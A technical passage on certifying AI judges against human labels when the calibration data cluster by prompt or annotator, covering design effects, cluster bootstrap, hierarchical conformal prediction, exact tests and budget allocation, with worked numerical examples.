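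If the judge will face new prompts, the evaluator should group duplicates and paraphrases, then keep each group on one side of the split. If the judge will also be compared with new annotators, the evaluator should keep each annotator on one side too. A success rate below 90% in such a test does not prove the certificate invalid, because a test half with few prompts can also be unrepresentative by chance. The evaluator can compare this rate with the one for random splits of the same pool and size, where prompts add less noise to both halves.

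### Estimating ρ from the calibration set

Evaluators can also check for dependence directly if the file records each item's prompt, annotator and labeling time. The most useful quantity to estimate is ρ, because it determines the design effect.

Suppose a judge decides ten answers to each of 30 prompts and disagrees with people on 36 of the 300, just few enough to pass the binomial test. Seventeen prompts have no disagreements, five have one, three have two, two have three, one has five and two have seven. Let d_j be the number of disagreements on prompt j and d̄ their mean, here 1.2. With K prompts and m answers per prompt, the variation between and within prompts is

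B = Σ(d_j − d̄)² / [m(K − 1)] = 114.8/290 = 0.396

W = Σ d_j(1 − d_j/m) / [K(m − 1)] = 20.2/270 = 0.075

If the labels were independent, B and W would be about equal. The estimate of ρ is

(B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W] = 0.321/1.069 = 0.30

This implies a design effect of about 3.7. When clusters differ in size, the usual adjustment replaces m with (n − Σm_j²/n)/(K − 1), where m_j is the size of cluster j and n is the total number of items. The evaluator should include only items the judge decides at the chosen threshold. Because ρ can change with the threshold, the evaluator should also repeat the calculation at slightly looser thresholds.

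### Shuffling and resampling clusters

A permutation test checks whether this much variation between prompts could be due to chance. The evaluator shuffles the prompt labels among the 300 decided items, recalculates Σ(d_j − d̄)², and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one. In the example, shuffled data would give about 31 on average with a standard deviation of about 8, so practically no shuffle would reach 114.8.

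The test is harder to interpret when labels share both prompts and annotators. If each annotator worked on different prompts, shuffling annotator identities across the whole set could make hard prompts look like unusual annotators. Where several people judged items from the same prompt, the evaluator can shuffle annotator identities within each prompt instead.

Another check compares two bootstrap intervals. The ordinary bootstrap draws 300 items at random with replacement, calculates the disagreement rate, and repeats this many times to see how much the rate varies. The cluster bootstrap instead draws 30 prompts with replacement and takes all ten items from each. In the example, the ordinary bootstrap gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points and an approximate 95% interval of 8% to 16%. The cluster bootstrap gives a standard error of 3.6 points and an interval of 5% to 19%. The squared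 ratio of the standard errors is 3.6, close to the design effect calculated from ρ.

This comparison is easy to explain to someone who has never heard of an intraclass correlation, and it works with clusters of any size. With few clusters, though, the cluster bootstrap also underestimates the uncertainty. Resampling five annotators makes the standard error about 11% too small on average, and a normal interval doesn't account for the uncertainty in that standard error. If the annotators' rates are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 85% of the time.

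### Plotting disagreements in labeling order

To look for drift, the evaluator can put the decided items in the order people labeled them, subtract the overall disagreement rate from each item's disagreement indicator, and plot the running total of the differences. The line starts and ends at zero. It rises where disagreements are more common than the overall rate and falls where they are less common.

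In the earlier example, a company revised its guidelines after 250 of 500 labels, and the disagreement rate rose from 8% to 18%. The running total would fall to about −12.5 at the midpoint and then climb back to zero. If the labels were independent and the rate were a constant 13%, it would move more than about 10 from zero at some point in only 5% of cases. The plot also shows roughly when the change happened, which can help the evaluator find its cause.

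Temporary effects are harder to detect. With 500 independent labels, the correlation between neighboring items has a standard error of about 0.045, so an estimate needs to be near 0.09 to be distinguishable from zero. In the earlier example, with 25 sessions of 20 labels and a correlation of 0.1 within sessions, the expected estimate is only about 0.095. A test based on neighbors would therefore miss the dependence about half the time, even though the dependence nearly triples the variance. Treating each session as a cluster and comparing B with W would detect it about 98% of the time under a normal approximation. Evaluators should record when each session begins and ends, because the order of the labels alone gives a much weaker test.

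### A clean result from five annotators

The diagnostics are weakest where the loss of information can be greatest, in calibration sets with many labels from a few people. In the earlier example of five annotators with 100 labels each and ρ = 0.02, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the differences between annotators only about 53% of the time. The estimate of ρ would be zero or negative about 14% of the time. (These figures and the ones below again assume normally distributed rates, so they are approximate for yes-or-no labels.)

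More labels from the same five people would help the test somewhat, because the estimate of each person's disagreement rate would be more precise. But the test would still find nothing if all five happened to have similar tastes.

An upper limit on ρ is more informative than a p-value. If the five annotators' results vary exactly as much as independent labels would, the estimate of ρ is zero, but the upper 95% confidence limit is still about 0.044, which corresponds to a design effect of 5.4. With 30 prompts of ten items and the same estimate, the upper limit on the design effect would be only about 1.6. An evaluator who corrects for clustering only when a test is significant would leave the five-annotator certificate uncorrected almost half the time.

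## Corrections that treat the cluster as the unit

An evaluator who can't estimate ρ reliably can use calibration methods that work for any value of ρ. The sample size in these methods is the number of prompts or annotators rather than the number of labels, so they need many prompts or annotators to certify a judge.

### Equal weight for every prompt

Lee and colleagues designed hierarchical conformal prediction for a new item from a new cluster. As in split conformal prediction, the evaluator scores the verdicts people gave and picks a threshold T, but each score now has a weight that depends on the size of its cluster. With K calibration prompts, the procedure is:

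1. Give each prompt a weight of 1/(K + 1) and divide it equally among the prompt's items.
2. Give the remaining 1/(K + 1) to a score of infinity, which stands in for the new prompt.
3. Set T to the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

If the evaluator could see the new prompt's scores, a threshold computed from all K + 1 prompts would treat the new one like the others, and the new item would fall at or below it with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the unseen scores with infinity can only raise the threshold. Under hierarchical exchangeability, therefore,

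1 − α ≤ capture rate ≤ 1 − α + 2/(K + 1)

where the upper limit also requires that different prompts never have tied scores.

In the earlier example of 15 prompts with ten items each, every item has a weight of 1/160. A 90% target requires 144 items, so T is the 144th-lowest score, while ordinary conformal prediction uses the 136th. If all scores within a prompt are identical, the 144th belongs to the highest-scoring prompt. A new prompt's score then has a 15/16 (93.8%) chance of being at or below T, compared with 87.5% for the ordinary threshold.

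The gain is larger when cluster sizes differ. When one of ten prompts supplied 91 of the 100 scores, ordinary calibration captured a new prompt's verdict only half the time. Giving each prompt equal weight sets the threshold T to the highest of the ten prompts' scores and raises the capture rate to 10/11, or 90.9%.

With too few clusters, the total weight of the finite scores is below the target. A 90% target needs at least nine clusters. If the clusters are five annotators, the finite scores have a total weight of 5/6, so for any target above 83.3% the threshold is infinite, the prediction set always contains both verdicts, and the judge abstains on every item.

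With equal weights, the guarantee applies to an item from a randomly chosen new prompt, so a prompt that a thousand people send counts as much as one that a single person sends.

### Pooling and subsampling

Dunn and colleagues had earlier proposed several methods besides Pooling CDFs. Subsampling Once draws one random item from each cluster and applies ordinary conformal prediction to these items. Double Conformal finds a cautious quantile within each cluster, then a cautious quantile of those quantiles. It needs large clusters, because at a 90% target the threshold is infinite unless each prompt has at least 19 answers.

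Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with a target of 80%:

| Method | Capture rate, 10 clusters of 2 | Interval width | Capture rate, 50 clusters of 5 | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| Pooling CDFs | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Subsampling Once | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Double Conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |

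Subsampling Once looks as good as hierarchical conformal prediction in the larger simulation, but its results vary more because it discards four fifths of the calibration data. The published standard errors imply that its capture rate had a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points across trials, compared with 3.1 for the hierarchical method.

Repeated Subsampling reduces this variation by drawing many subsamples and averaging their p-values. The average of several valid p-values need not be valid, but twice the average always is, so Dunn and colleagues could only prove a capture rate of 1 − 2α. Lee and colleagues improved this to 1 − α by showing that the method is equivalent to hierarchical conformal prediction on resampled items. Unlike the weaker result, their proof also requires cluster sizes to be exchangeable.

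### When the new cluster already has some labels

Sometimes a few labels from the new cluster are available before the judge has to predict the next one, such as when a new annotator has already labeled four items. Hierarchical conformal prediction has to discard these labels because adding them to the calibration set would break the symmetry between clusters. The new annotator has four labels only because the evaluator stopped there, while the other annotators' totals were determined differently.

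Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, restore the symmetry by borrowing a cluster size. Suppose 60 earlier annotators have ten labels each:

1. Keep the earlier annotators who have more than four labels, here all 60.
2. Pick one at random as a "donor", treat the new annotator as someone who will also supply ten labels, and remove the donor from the calibration set.
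3. Use the first two labels from each remaining annotator, including the new one, to adapt the score to that person.
4. Give each of the 60 people a weight of 1/60. The new annotator's share covers eight labels, of which two have known scores and six count as infinite.

The infinite score now has a weight of 0.0125 instead of 0.0164 (1/61). The adapted score probably matters more, because it can reflect an individual's taste for short answers. The capture rate is still at least 1 − α on average, but Mallick and colleagues assume that a cluster's size is unrelated to its labels. That would be false if annotators who disagree with the judge tended to quit early.

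### From prediction sets to a certificate

These methods give average guarantees for prediction sets, not the high-probability guarantee in Jung and colleagues' certificate. To keep that certificate valid with clustered labels, an evaluator can replace the binomial test at each threshold and leave the fixed-sequence testing unchanged. The new test needs independent units, so the evaluator can reduce each prompt's labels to a single label or an average.

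Medical researchers face a similar choice in trials that assign treatments to whole hospitals. *Conformal causal inference for cluster randomized trials* (Wang, Li and Yu, 2024) gives one interval for a treatment's effect on a new hospital and another for its effect on a single patient there. The hospital-level interval can use hospital averages, which are independent, but the patient-level interval also requires patients within a hospital to be exchangeable.

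No known study applies either approach to AI judges, so the tests and figures below are derivations from standard inequalities, not published results.

### One answer per prompt

If the evaluator draws one labeled answer at random from each prompt, and the prompts are independent, the drawn answers are independent too. The binomial test is then exact for a new prompt, no matter how strongly answers to the same prompt are correlated.

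With 80 prompts and a judge that decides 60% of items, about 48 of the drawn items are decided. For a target of 85% and δ = 0.1,

P(Bin(48, 0.15) ≤ 3) = 0.057

P(Bin(48, 0.15) ≤ 4) = 0.134

so the judge may have at most 3 disagreements, an observed agreement of about 94%. A judge whose true agreement is 90% passes only 28% of the time, and one whose true agreement is 95% passes 78% of the time.

The evaluator must draw each answer before checking whether the judge decides it. Drawing only from decided answers would give more data but change the quantity being estimated. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and the judge decides every answer to them, with 5% disagreement. The other half are hard, and it decides a fifth of the answers to them, with 35% disagreement. Its disagreement rate among all decided answers is 10%. With ten answers per prompt, drawing one decided answer from every prompt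 that has any would give about 19%, because hard prompts would count nearly as much as easy ones.

The evaluator should also draw only once and keep the same answers for every threshold. Redrawing until the judge passes would invalidate the certificate. Averaging the binomial p-values from many draws and doubling the result is valid and avoids depending on a single draw, but it makes the test much harder to pass. For the judge with 90% agreement, the average p-value is typically around 0.28 when answers to the same prompt are only weakly correlated. To pass, the judge would need an average of 0.05 or lower, so it would almost always fail.

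### Bounds on prompt averages

The alternative uses every label. For each prompt, the evaluator averages SCOPE's accounting over all the labeled answers, with an abstention counting as 0:

V_j = average over prompt j of decided × (disagreement − α)

The expected value of V_j is the judge's coverage times R − α, so it is negative exactly when the disagreement rate R is below α. The averages for different prompts are independent, and with α = 0.15 they lie between −0.15 and 0.85. The judge passes if an upper bound on their expected value is zero or lower.

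Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound from the range alone. When the range has width 1, the bound is the observed average of the V_j plus

√[ln(1/δ)/(2K)]

With 80 prompts and δ = 0.1, this margin is 0.12. But if the judge decides 60% of items and never disagrees with people, the observed average is only −0.15 × 0.6 = −0.09, so the test can't certify even this judge. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of the items it decides, the expected average is −0.03, and the margin does not fall to 0.03 until there are about 1,280 prompts. With that many prompts, the judge still has only about a 50% chance of passing.

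Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it allows for much more variation than the V_j usually have. A sharper version, also due to Hoeffding, takes account of the fact that quantities between −0.15 and 0.85 with an average near zero can't vary as much as those with an average near the middle of the range. It needs about 615 prompts. Empirical Bernstein bounds instead estimate the variance v of the V_j from the data. A common one has the margin

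√[2v ln(2/δ)/K] + 7 ln(2/δ)/[3(K − 1)]

If the V_j have a standard deviation of 0.12, the margin falls to 0.03 at about 440 prompts. With 80 prompts, the last term alone is 0.088, and the total margin is no smaller than Hoeffding's.

A product test adapts to small variation without estimating the variance. The evaluator starts with 1, multiplies by (1 − V_j) for each prompt, and passes the judge if the final product is at least 1/δ, here 10. If the true disagreement rate exceeds 15%, each factor has an expected value below 1, and so does the product, because the prompts are independent. Since the product is also never negative, it then has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10. Statisticians call more flexible versions of this idea testing by betting.

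When a prompt has ten answers, six of them decided, and the judge agrees with people on all six, the factor is 1.09. Twenty-seven such prompts are enough to pass. If the judge disagrees with people on all six, the factor is 0.49, which cancels the gain from about eight prompts with full agreement.

The table assumes ten answers per prompt, 10% disagreement, ρ = 0.3, and a judge that decides each answer independently with probability 60%. Under these assumptions, the V_j have a standard deviation of about 0.12.

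| Test | Prompts needed for an even chance of certifying the judge | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,280 | 12,800 |
| Sharper Hoeffding | 615 | 6,150 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 440 | 4,400 |
| Binomial test, one answer per prompt | 155 | 155 |
| Product test | 110 | 1,100 |

The extra answers are worth having only with the product test, and only when there are enough prompts. With 80 prompts, the product test passes this judge about 30% of the time, compared with 28% for one answer per prompt. With 200 prompts, it passes the judge about 84% of the time, compared with about 58% for one answer per prompt.

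### SCOPE's condition with clusters

SCOPE's proof overlooks that swapping in a new item can change the threshold. This gap matters because SCOPE's loss is not monotone. A stricter threshold raises the total when it removes an agreement and lowers it when it removes a disagreement. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard method with an average guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses.

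He offers a guarantee that depends on how stable the chosen threshold is. For a selection rule like SCOPE's but without the −1, let J be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when one of the n + 1 items is removed. The expected loss then exceeds its target by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[J]/(n + 1)

With 300 calibration items, α = 0.15 and an average J of 2, the excess is 1.1 percentage points. Angelopoulos subtracts this excess from the guaranteed accuracy among decided items. But the loss is an average over all items, so the excess should first be divided by the judge's coverage, which makes it 1.9 points at 60% coverage. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) likewise distinguishes stability bounds on the expected loss from direct guarantees for accepted items.

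J should be small when the judge's confidence ranks its errors well, and Angelopoulos suggests estimating it by resampling. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that when the threshold is chosen from a finite list, the excess grows only logarithmically with the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows. It also proves that this rate can't generally be improved for the usual selection rule without further assumptions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) uses the same loss as SCOPE and claims control only in the limit as the sample grows. Its rule accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, much as fixed-sequence testing does.

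SCOPE's argument can be repeated with prompts in place of items. Suppose each prompt has m labeled answers:

1. The calibration prompts contribute at most −c in total, where c is the safety margin.
2. The new prompt has m answers, each of which can add at most 1 − α.
3. The total over all K + 1 prompts is therefore at most −c + m(1 − α), which is zero or lower if c ≥ m(1 − α).

SCOPE rounds 1 − α up to 1, which gives the −1 in its condition. When each cluster has m items, the same rounding gives −m instead. For 300 decided items, ten from each of thirty prompts, the condition on the number of disagreements k becomes k − 45 ≤ −10, which allows 35 disagreements instead of 44.

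This derivation corrects the size of the margin but does not close the gap in the proof. The judge in the earlier example had an uninformative confidence score and 16% disagreement. With ρ = 0.3 within prompts and a fixed threshold that decides all 300 items, it meets the original condition about 39% of the time and the corrected one about 15%, under a normal approximation. Even when it passes, its disagreement rate on future decided items is still 16%.

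An evaluator who wants an average guarantee with a sound proof can control a different quantity, the share of all items on which the judge both decides and disagrees with people. This share can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter, so standard conformal risk control applies with the prompt as the unit. Let w_j be the share for prompt j. The evaluator chooses the loosest threshold at which

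(Σ w_j + 1)/(K + 1) ≤ β

With 80 prompts and β = 9%, the average w_j can be at most 7.9%. If the judge decides 60% of items, a limit of 9% of all items corresponds to 15% of decided ones. But the guarantee doesn't constrain coverage, so a judge that decided only 30% of items could disagree with people on 30% of those.

### Approximate corrections

Exact tests that treat prompts as units require a lot of resources, so most evaluators will consider approximations. In the earlier diagnostic example, a judge disagreed with people on 36 of 300 decided items from 30 prompts, and the estimated ρ was 0.30. This judge passes the ordinary binomial test, with an upper bound of 14.8% on its disagreement rate.

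The simplest correction puts the effective sample size into the binomial formula. The evaluator divides both the 300 items and the 36 disagreements by the design effect of 3.7, which gives about 81 items and 9.7 disagreements. Because 9.7 isn't a whole number, the evaluator uses the continuous version of the binomial bound. Under this correction, the judge can have at most 28 disagreements among the original 300 items and still pass, so with 36 it fails.

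A cluster-robust standard error doesn't require ρ. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the expected number of disagreements from the actual number and squares the difference. With K prompts, n decided items in total, n_j of them from prompt j, and an observed disagreement rate r,

standard error = √[K/(K − 1) × Σ(d_j − r n_j)²]/n

where d_j is the number of disagreements on prompt j. In the example this is 3.6 percentage points, and the upper bound is 12% + 1.31 × 3.6%, or about 16.8%. The multiplier comes from a t distribution with 29 degrees of freedom, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. The cluster bootstrap gives nearly the same standard error, so the judge fails there too.

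These corrections work well with enough clusters. If the true ρ is 0.3, a judge with exactly 15% disagreement has about an 8% chance of 28 or fewer disagreements, which is within the permitted 10%. But if the evaluator had estimated ρ as 0.1, the limit would have been 33 disagreements, and the chance of a false certificate would have been about 17%.

Five annotators are too few for a bound that uses the normal distribution. If their disagreement rates are normally distributed, a nominal 10% error rate becomes about 13% with a cluster-robust standard error and 16% with the cluster bootstrap. Using the t distribution instead corrects this as long as the rates are roughly normal.

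Per-prompt disagreement rates may be far from normal when most of the errors come from a few prompts. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on every answer to 15% of prompts and on no others. With thirty prompts, the judge passes under the t-based bound whenever the sample includes two or fewer of these prompts, which happens 15% of the time. With five prompts, there is a 44% chance that the sample includes none of them. The estimated disagreement rate and standard error would then both be zero, so the judge would pass with an upper bound of 0%.

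*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such corrections on real benchmark scores. The benchmarks included GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each grade-school math template, and SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu repeatedly drew small test sets and checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the score on the full pool.

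With 100 math problems from ten templates, ordinary intervals contained the score 51% of the time and cluster bootstrap intervals 85%. With 40 programming tasks from two repositories, cluster bootstrap intervals contained the score 53% of the time. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, these intervals never contained the score, because resampling a single repository produces no variation between repositories.

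Qiu had more success estimating ρ from pilot data outside the evaluated set, either other math questions or earlier systems' results on the same programming tasks. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect raised their success rate to 93–98% on the clustered sets. On the test with ten templates, the same correction reached only 76% for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

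These experiments did not involve judges or annotators, but they suggest that an evaluator with few clusters should estimate ρ from a pilot rather than from the calibration set, provided the pilot closely resembles the new evaluation. Even on the same programming tasks, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems, so a value from one judge may be wrong for another.

### Spending a labeling budget

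A set of 800 labels could cover ten answers to each of 80 prompts or one answer to each of 800 prompts. In the example of a judge with 10% disagreement and 60% coverage, both exact tests pass it about 30% of the time with 80 prompts. With 800 prompts, the judge decides about 480 items and the binomial test allows 61 disagreements, so the judge passes about 98% of the time.

If 800 prompts are too expensive, about 340 may be enough. With one answer to each, this judge has roughly an 80% chance of passing.

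Qiu found the same pattern in benchmark scores. With 100 math problems, the standard deviation of the score rose as the problems came from fewer templates:

| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points |

Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation between problems. Repositories mattered much less, with a typical ρ of about 0.04. But 40 programming tasks from two repositories provided only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

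When annotators are also a sample, the evaluator has to divide the budget among prompts, annotators and labels. Suppose a prompt costs as much as c_p labels, and recruiting and training an annotator costs as much as c_a. Minimizing the crossed-variance formula from the discussion of annotators, for a budget worth B labels, gives

prompts = B√(ρ_p/c_p)/S

annotators = B√(ρ_a/c_a)/S

labels = B√(1 − ρ_p − ρ_a)/S

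where

S = √(ρ_p c_p) + √(ρ_a c_a) + √(1 − ρ_p − ρ_a)

and the effective sample size is B/S². The formulas assume that each annotator labels at most one item per prompt and that the judge decides every item. For a judge that abstains, c_p and c_a should be relative to the cost of a decided label.

In one example, the budget equals the cost of 1,000 labels, a prompt costs as much as 2 labels, an annotator costs as much as 20, ρ_p = 0.1 and ρ_a = 0.02. The best plan has about 111 prompts, 16 annotators and 465 labels, and its effective sample size is about 246. Nearly a third of the budget goes to recruiting and training annotators, even though ρ_a is small. Hiring only five annotators would leave enough money for 150 prompts and 600 labels, but the effective sample size would fall to about 163.

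Sixteen annotators are too few for an exact certificate of agreement with people in general. The binomial test needs at least fifteen decided items, each from a different annotator, so at 60% coverage even a perfect judge would need about 25 annotators. If each annotator labels 100 items with ρ_a = 0.02, the product test needs about 80 annotators to give a judge with 10% disagreement an even chance of certification. More labels per annotator would barely reduce that number, because an exact test must allow for the possibility that a few people disagree with the judge on almost everything. With a smaller panel, the evaluator must either assume that annotators' rates are roughly normal or certify agreement with that panel only.

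All these plans need a value of ρ before labeling starts. Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. On the math benchmark, with a pilot of 15 questions, the predicted increase in standard deviation was mostly between 11% too low and 16% too high. With six questions, the errors ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. The pilot and evaluation data must not share sources. Qiu first split the math templates by difficulty level and found that versions of the same original question were in both sets.

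The predictions were accurate only when they accounted for the size of the template pool. A score varies less than the textbook formula implies when the sample includes a large share of the available templates, and ignoring this caused errors of 13–21% on the math problems. Evaluators should make this adjustment when a judge's certificate covers a fixed list of questions. If the judge will face new prompts, the ordinary design effect is correct, because the calibration prompts are a small part of what users might send.

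A pilot can cost more than a single evaluation, as it did on the math benchmark, so it is worthwhile mainly when the evaluator will reuse the result. Human labels from an earlier certification can serve as a free pilot. The evaluator can run the new judge on the old items, calculate ρ at several thresholds, and then decide how many new prompts to label.
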